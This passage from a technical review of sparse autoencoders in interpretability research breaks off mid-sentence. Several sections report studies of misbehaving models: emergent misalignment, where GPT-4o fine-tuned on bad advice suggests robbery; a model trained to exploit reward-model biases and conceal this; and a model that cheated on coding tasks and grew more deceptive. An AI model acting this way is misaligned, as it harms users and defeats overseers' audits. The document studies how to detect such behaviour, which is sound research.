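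Another reader agreed that using one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made much difference. The results on artificial data show that current SAEs also fall short when every target is a real feature. On real tasks, both explanations could be true, and a low score does not show which matters more.

An SAE can therefore describe the model correctly and still get a low score. This could happen if researchers tested "mine" and "yours" latents from OthelloGPT with labels for black and white discs. Similarly, a high score shows that the latents contain information about a label, but not that the model treats the labelled property as a unit.

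One way to raise the scores is to train the SAE with labels. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, fine-tuned SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on 100,000 labelled examples of toxic and non-toxic text, and on another 100,000 labelled for sentiment. This could be sensible for someone who needs to detect toxicity, but the resulting dictionary is no longer unsupervised and is not independent evidence that the model represents toxicity as a feature.

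All these studies measure how useful latents are for detecting properties that someone has already labelled. For those properties, a linear or attention probe is usually the better first choice, with Rakuten's filter as the main exception. The studies do not measure whether SAEs can find properties that nobody has thought to label, because an ordinary probe needs labels and so cannot be compared on that task. Another reply to Kantamneni and Engels said that "these results are not very important" for someone interested only in such discovery.

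## Finding properties that nobody had labelled

An SAE's dictionary may contain a latent for a property that nobody has thought to label. To measure this advantage over probes, researchers have to check whether SAEs lead to true, unexpected findings, and whether methods that take fewer resources would also have led to them.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish "acting on known concepts" from "discovering unknown concepts" to explain why SAEs fail in some studies and succeed in others. When acting on a known concept, a researcher starts with the concept as an input, for example to detect whether a text mentions dogs or to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. AxBench and the 113 probing datasets tested tasks of this kind. In discovery, the concept is the output. A researcher asks what makes people click on a headline, and the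 answer might be "surprise". "Unknown" means only that the researcher could not have named the concept as the answer beforehand.

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often do worse than probes and prompts on known concepts. But those methods are poorly suited to listing candidate concepts, whereas an SAE's dictionary is a finite list that a researcher can search.

Even an unreliable latent can be useful for discovery. A latent for surprise that turns on for only half of the surprising headlines would make a bad detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the concept. A language model can then label every headline for surprise without using the latent, and the researcher can test whether those labels predict clicks. If the latent's description was wrong, they probably won't. This check can't recover missed concepts, because a concept with no latent, or only a very weak one, never gets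 onto the list of concepts to test.

Someone also has to decide which latents to read. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) point out in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that people can examine only a small fraction of a modern dictionary by hand. They built a map that groups 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model, by the similarity of their descriptions. Browsing the map turned up specialised latents for dashes and list markers, which are real patterns but ones few people need to know about. Studies with more interesting results have narrowed the list of latents by using an outcome, such as clicks, or by comparing two models. This step often reintroduces labels, although they describe the outcome rather than the concept.

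### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Several of the same researchers had already built a tool for this kind of search, a three-step method described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

1. Turn each text into an embedding, which is one vector for the whole text, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline.
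3. Show a language model some texts that activate a selected latent strongly and some that do not activate it, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".

On artificial datasets with known answers, this method beat the alternatives by at least 0.06 in F1. On real datasets it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses. The alternatives included prompting a language model to propose hypotheses, topic models, counts of short phrases, and selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, without an SAE. The comparison with that last alternative is the best test of whether the SAE helps. Peng and colleagues report that human raters also found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful.

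This is fairly good evidence against the objection that one could just ask a language model to read the texts. Movva and colleagues' method also used 10 to 100 times less computing power than recent methods based on language models. But the comparison dates from February 2025, and a current language model would do much better on the same headlines.

A selected latent can predict the outcome for an uninteresting reason. One dictionary trained on speeches in the US Congress had a latent for North Dakota, which could predict a speaker's party simply because of who represents the state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step to account for factors the researcher already knows about. A latent can also look predictive by chance. If someone tests 4,000 latents unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% level,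 about 200 will look significant. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE concepts with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

These discoveries are about headlines and speeches. The SAE has to capture differences between texts, but the method can work even if the language model that produced the embeddings doesn't use the latents. To learn about a model, researchers have to compare its activations and then intervene on them.

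### From bad advice to a toxic persona

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave maliciously on other subjects. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When the model was then asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. "Bad car advice" describes the training data but not the change in the model, so it was not obvious what to probe for.

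Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the change with an SAE of 2.1 million latents.

1. They trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text.
2. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and recorded each latent's average strength.
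3. They ranked the latents by how much this average rose after fine-tuning, combining the results from nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate. Ten latents stood out for producing malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with the same ten latents, which made malicious answers rarer.
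6. They read the texts that activated the ten latents most strongly and wrote descriptions.

The latent with the strongest effect turned on for quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, for jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the other latents concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Imitating them makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation, and the model also picks up the characters' other habits.

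The toxic persona latent was tenth in the ranking from the third step. Six of the other nine latents that could control the behaviour ranked between 249th and 573rd, so reading only the top of the list would have missed most of them.

Wang and colleagues then tested the toxic persona latent on new cases. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, and the latent became clearly more active with as little as 5% bad data. Malicious answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the 44 prompts but had become more deceptive in other tests.

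The search was only partly unsupervised, because the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it and used a language model to grade the answers. When they dropped the prompts and ranked latents by their activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading 100 descriptions might well have noticed them. But the researchers do not know how the steering step would work without a way to grade the behaviour. They also describe the case as relatively easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and its effect was large.

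### Reaching the same finding without an SAE

Wang and colleagues also found signs of personas in a model's written reasoning. They trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or characters such as AntiGPT that people use in jailbreaks. A reader could have guessed from these passages that personas were involved, but this method works only if the model mentions them in its reasoning.

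Researchers can work with activations without an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. Researchers can compute such a direction with difference-in-means and interpret it as they would an SAE latent, by looking for the texts whose activations lie furthest along it.

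The two approaches are closely related. An SAE writes each activation as a fixed offset plus a sum of latents plus an error e. Averaging over the prompts and subtracting gives

mean(x after) − mean(x before) = Σ Δᵢdᵢ + mean(e after) − mean(e before)

The left side is the difference-in-means direction, Δᵢ is the change in the average strength of latent i, and dᵢ is that latent's direction. Ranking latents by Δᵢ therefore splits the difference-in-means direction into parts that people can interpret separately, but leaves out any change that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

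In the OpenAI study, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents produced factual errors. A single average direction would have mixed these effects. Still, no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one latent. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they are reporting their experience and did not measure the difference.

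A University of Bonn study suggests that the finding is not limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while latents related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Steering with single latents made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

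Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from a public training corpus for the likely origin of these latents. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This fits the idea that models learn the personas from ordinary human writing, but only retraining a model without such stories could show that the stories are the cause.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* rates an intervention that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a latent plays a part in the model's mechanism. Stronger evidence would also rule out other ways the model could produce the same behaviour. By that standard, the persona studies provide moderate evidence, which is more than a description of the examples that most activate a latent would provide.

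### A model with a hidden objective

A harder test of discovery is to give investigators a model with a hidden property and see whether they can find it. Anthropic researchers built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, investigators have to discover that the model's odd habits come from exploiting what it has learned about reward models.

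SAEs seemed to work well in the first audits, in 2025, but their success depended on the data they were trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models carried out the audit. These auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating text.

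Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably help the auditors, whatever other tools they had. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. An auditor who did not already know about the bias would therefore have found several habits without learning what explained them.

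Keyword search, which doesn't use an SAE, did much better in one version of the audit. When the auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often searched for a term like "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. They did worse when they could search the data from every stage, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly looked there. Keyword search is easy to run, but it requires access to the training data and a reasonable guess about what to search for.

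### Translating activations into text

The tool that did help the auditors was a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it learns to reconstruct activations without labels for their contents, but it describes each activation in a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

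‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The explanations in the study preserved enough information to reconstruct 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each passage. NLAs need no labelled concepts, but these summaries influence the style of the explanations and probably what they mention.

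In the audit, the automated auditors used NLAs to find the hidden objective without any training data. A typical auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for its activations and found references to known biases of reward models. Sometimes the explanations included the name of the fictional Oxford study.

The comparison with SAEs was slightly uneven. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents, even though the text used to train the NLA did not. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. An auditor looking for a new secret would not know which layer to choose. NLAs trained on a later layer produced explanations that mentioned particular biases but not the concept of reward-model bias.

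NLAs have also helped researchers find a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of the activations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, and often before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. In one case the prompt contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. Finding these examples confirmed their suspicion much better than a plausible explanation would have.

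One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeats a finding from sparse dictionaries. In 2025, other Anthropic researchers studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Using a close relative of SAEs, they found a "rabbit" latent active at the end of that line, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The NLA's explanations for Opus 4.6 also mentioned a rabbit at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, edited the rest to match, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts worked cleanly.

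The main weakness of NLAs is that their explanations contain invented details, often names or quotations that do not appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they cannot check claims about what the model is computing this way. The verbalizer might also use an activation to infer something that the original model never computed. An SAE latent is a much simpler function of the activation, so it is less prone to this kind of error.

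SAEs also take far less compute to run than NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for texts of more than about ten thousand tokens. The researchers therefore recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's deliberately wrong answer of 492 and reported 491. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. An SAE latent for numbers ending in 91 supported this. It was already active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than a latent for the calculator's 92 did.

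Other methods also turn activations into words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about activations, but this requires a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers, and someone still has to think of the question. The Jacobian lens doesn't require a question, and uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* in which an improved version of the lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

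Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research that could help AI safety within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explains that the team is giving less attention to its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch less misbehaviour. This creates a more urgent need for methods that inspect activations directly. People investigating unwanted behaviour also often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

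## Control experiments on where the latents come from

Steering with the persona latents in GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour as their descriptions predicted. But most latents have only a description and a score, and both could look good even if the language model had learned nothing interesting. A latent might instead reflect regularities in the text, accidents of the SAE's training or the way researchers measure interpretability. Control experiments test these explanations, often by removing what the language model or the SAE has learned and checking how far the scores fall.

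### Latents from untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered copies of the same models.

| Version | Weights | Vectors for the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
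| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random in one version, learned in another |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

In the noise control, a word such as "dog" gets a different vector every time it appears, so the network's input doesn't identify the word. In every other version, each token has its own fixed vector.

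For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marks showed where the latent turns on. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random transformers overlapped those for the trained one, and only the noise control scored near chance. The trained and random transformers differed more in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

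The latents suggest why random networks do so well. In a transformer with random weights and random token vectors, one latent turned on for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only that token in common. A latent like this is easy to describe, but finding one doesn't require a trained transformer.

A random layer can preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz + n, where z is a sparse list of properties, the columns of D are their directions and n is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + Wn. This changes the directions of the properties but leaves z as sparse as before. Transformers also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, these steps did not destroy the sparse structure and may have added some.

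To look for differences that the scores had missed, they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token i. A latent that turns on for a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed lower and did not rise. High entropy alone means little, because the latents from the noise control had high entropy and no clear meaning. But only the trained transformers had many latents that responded to a variety of tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

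This result undermines average description scores as evidence that a model has learned concepts. It doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless, as Heap and colleagues explicitly note. It also doesn't weaken the evidence from interventions, since a random transformer makes no sensible predictions for a latent to affect. On board games, where single-token latents are not enough to recover the position, SAEs on a random network scored far below those on a trained one.

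### SAEs that keep their random starting values

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the language model intact and limits what the SAE can learn. Its main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one baseline, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. In the soft-frozen baseline, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE learns only thresholds and decoder directions.

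One test uses labels to pick the single latent that best detects a property, such as a person's profession. Another, called RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can edit one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French. The scores are averages for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Best single latent (chance is 0.5) | RAVEL |
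|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Language models could also predict activations from the descriptions of soft-frozen latents with an accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained latents. The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it takes the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. In the paper's own significance tests, which cover two models and three layers, the trained SAE was clearly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single latents and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

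Two of the baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns, and it alone determines when a latent turns on. Description scores and single-latent detection depend only on when latents turn on. The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal too. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction lets a decoder direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

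The random encoder is the best test of whether meaningless activation patterns can pass, and it did noticeably worse, with only about 30% of its latents having description scores above 0.7. Its best single latents still beat chance by 0.138, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE, probably because using labels to choose among 73,728 random patterns will turn up a few that fit. A single-latent score therefore means little until the score from a random dictionary of the same size is subtracted.

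RAVEL has a similar weakness. It uses examples to learn which latents to change, and a large enough set of random directions can be combined into almost any edit. On layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished the SAE from the baselines.

The paper also tests SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time. The most common appeared in one of every 16 activations and the rarest in one of every 316,000. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned the right directions, though the features in this test were independent of each other,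 unlike those in language. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its random baselines scored close to the trained version.

### Different starting values give different dictionaries

Much of an SAE's dictionary can depend on chance, even when the SAE learns a lot from the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the average similarity within pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

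By this measure, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents without a partner had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The most similar latent in the other run had only a vague description, about characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the other SAE could easily have concluded that the model did not represent these abbreviations.

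Overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. It increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also cites a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual latents often fail to recur, but the subspaces they span mostly recur. Two runs can evidently capture much the same information but divide it differently among their latents. If so, a group of latents that recovers a board in every run is better evidence than one striking latent from a single run.

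Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. When two of them contain similar latents, the shared starting values may be part of the reason.

### Larger dictionaries do not settle on one set of units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether a big enough dictionary would find the model's real features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

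Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent holds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latent in an SAE half the size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing this information, not just representing it more coarsely.

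However, some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, so the larger dictionary is not just the smaller one with latents added. The sparsity objective can reward such combinations, for example one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for the colour and the shape.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 to see whether latents divide into parts. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

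This is good evidence that the directions have common components, but weaker evidence that the model has no Einstein feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part could be exactly what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The usual doubts about SAEs also apply to the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues' practical advice to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task is easier to accept.

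The lack of a single set of units matters more for the claim that the model computes with those units than for the claim that some latents carry information about a world.

### How the latent for the letter L misses "lion"

Feature absorption leaves gaps in latents that otherwise seem to have a clear meaning. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words, because anyone can label those correctly.

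Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along a direction g and the word "lion" along a direction t, where g and t have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for "lion" is g + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct it. An SAE whose "lion" latent points along (g + t)/√2 needs only that one, at a strength of about 1.41. Since "lion" always starts with L, the SAE never has to represent the word without the letter, so using the combined latent doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate.

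The general latent then has to stay off for "lion". Encoder weights of g − t achieve this, giving 1 − 1 = 0 for "lion". They give 1 for "lamp" if its direction is at right angles to both g and t. The latent seems to mean "starts with L" and turns on only for words that do, but it stays off for "lion". In this example, deleting the latent to remove the model's knowledge of first letters would leave that knowledge intact for "lion". Chanin and colleagues found a real case in which the absorbing latent influenced the model's use of the first letter while the first-letter latent was off.

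None of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested identified first letters as well as a linear probe, and the latents' precision and recall varied widely. Finding these failures requires labels. In the usual procedure, which *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, researchers train a probe for each letter, use the labels to select the latents that detect it best, and count the words on which those latents fail. If nobody has labelled a property, researchers have no list of words to check and would miss the failures.

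Changing how an SAE is trained can reduce absorption. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", so that words that usually occur together did so less often. On a score where 100 is best, very sparse Matryoshka SAEs improved from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. SAEs with more active latents had less absorption to begin with, and on Gemma masking made their score slightly worse.

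Absorption may be one reason many latents in the chess model had high precision but low recall for the contents of a square. A latent for a particular configuration could activate in place of a more general one, which would then miss those cases.

Other information ends up in no latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a study by Engels, Smith and Tegmark in which a linear function of the original activation predicted much of an SAE's reconstruction error. That suggests the SAE leaves out something systematic as well as noise. Engels and colleagues have also argued that some features are not single directions. Leask and colleagues note that in GPT-2, a group of latents reconstructs the days of the week as a cycle. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single latent can represent the day. Paulo and Belrose suggest that separate runs might represent such shapes with different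 sets of directions, which would make their dictionaries differ more.

### Massive activations distort two common measures

Many language models produce a few enormous activation values at particular tokens, often the first one. These massive activations make attention heads attend to those tokens regardless of the tokens' meaning. They can also put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

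*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows what this does to the variance an SAE explains. An SAE usually reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

share unexplained outside PC1 ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − w)

When PC1 accounts for 99% of the total variance (w = 0.99), an SAE that leaves only 0.2% of the total unexplained has missed 20% of the variance outside PC1. The worst measured case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

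The distortion also affects which latents seem important. Researchers often rank latents by how much worse the model's predictions become when each one is deleted. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from different starting values, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would instead expect the latents that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find again.

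This happens because TopK allows many ways to rebuild PC1. Suppose PC1 points along (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) with strength 10 rebuilds it exactly. So do two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with strengths of 6.25, because their sideways parts, perpendicular to PC1, cancel. Both solutions satisfy TopK equally well as long as enough latents are available, and each run finds a different set of tilted directions. Deleting one of the two latents leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which has a sideways part that the original activation didn't have. In four models, removing only the sideways parts of the top latents caused 88–100% of the damage. A large effect on the output can therefore come from how the SAE arranged its latents, without a corresponding feature in the model.

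An L1 penalty favours the single latent because one activation of 10 is less than the sum of two activations of 6.25. Adding this penalty to GPT-2's SAEs raised the share of recurring top latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the reconstruction also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. For existing SAEs, researchers can exclude latents that point partly along PC1 from the ranking. This raised the success rate of edits intended to switch a model between "is" and "are" from zero to 9% in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B.

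This finding resolves only part of the problem of unstable dictionaries. The latents that rebuild PC1 make up only about 1% of those in use, and even after the correction, 32% to 56% of all latents had no match in another run. The effect also depends on the model. In Gemma 2, the top latents were already highly reproducible, and the effect barely changes the original Gemma Scope's figures for explained variance.

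### How reliable SAEBench is

Developers usually compare new SAE designs using SAEBench, a collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. The table gives the scores of one Gemma Scope SAE and the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be due to the test's randomness.

| Test | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
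|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well one latent detects a label, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a description predicts when a latent turns on | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting 10 latents removes a probe's bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
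| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting 50 latents harms one probe and spares related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the noise is nearly as large as the score. On sparse probing, trained SAEs beat SAEs with random decoders by only 0.029, which is less than the smallest reliable difference for that test. Averaging those scores over three runs reduced the noise, but the small gap may still reflect weakness in the test as much as weakness in the SAEs.

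A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared each SAE's test scores with how well its directions matched those features. Sparse probing scores tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for tasks built entirely from features the SAEs had the capacity to learn. Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, had a correlation of about zero. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted instead of 10, its correlation with the match was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On real activations, scores on the last two tests could also fall as an SAE trained for longer.

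Chanin recommends dropping these two tests. This weakens some of the evidence for newer designs, including part of Narayanaswamy and colleagues' case for masking, since they report gains on both. The most reliable test in the audit, sae-probes, uses the 113 labelled datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, so checking unsupervised dictionaries against labels is still the best available way to rank them. Even sae-probes had trouble separating close variants of one design.

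### Controls for a world-model claim

Someone who claims that a set of latents shows a world model should now run at least these controls.

1. Train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and score it in the same way. The score should fall a long way.
2. Repeat the search for matching latents in an SAE of the same size with a random encoder. This shows how much comes from having so many latents to choose from.
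3. Train several SAEs from different starting values and in more than one size. The same information about the world should be there each time, even if the latents divide it differently.
4. Count the cases where a latent should turn on but doesn't, and test whether a linear probe can read the missing information from other latents or from the reconstruction error.
5. Check whether one direction dominates the activations before relying on explained variance or on a ranking of latents by their effect.
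6. Edit the latents, keep the reconstruction error in place, and compare the result with edits of the same size along other directions.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* uses a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues to show that a successful edit can mislead researchers about how a model normally works. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property, but has no effect on later layers. The second is normally 0, but changing it affects later layers. A researcher takes an input at (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of another input at (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes as if the model used the property, but the edit worked through a coordinate that the model does not normally use for it. To guard against this, researchers can check that edited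 activations resemble ones that occur naturally, and that blocking the supposed route removes the model's normal behaviour.

The game experiments ran different controls from this list. Karvonen and colleagues ran the random-weight control on chess and Othello, while Spies and colleagues checked one of their maze models with a second SAE and edited the latents they found. Few studies of ordinary language models can do as much, mainly because the fourth control requires knowing what is true of the world at each point in the text. Random-weight controls and repeated runs don't require such labels, so these studies should include them.

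## What theory says each method can recover

Suppose a language model stores its features as directions, with most of them off at any moment. Mathematicians studied how to recover features like these long before language models existed, under the names sparse coding and compressed sensing. Their results help explain when a probe or an SAE should find the features, and why each can fail.

In symbols, the activation is

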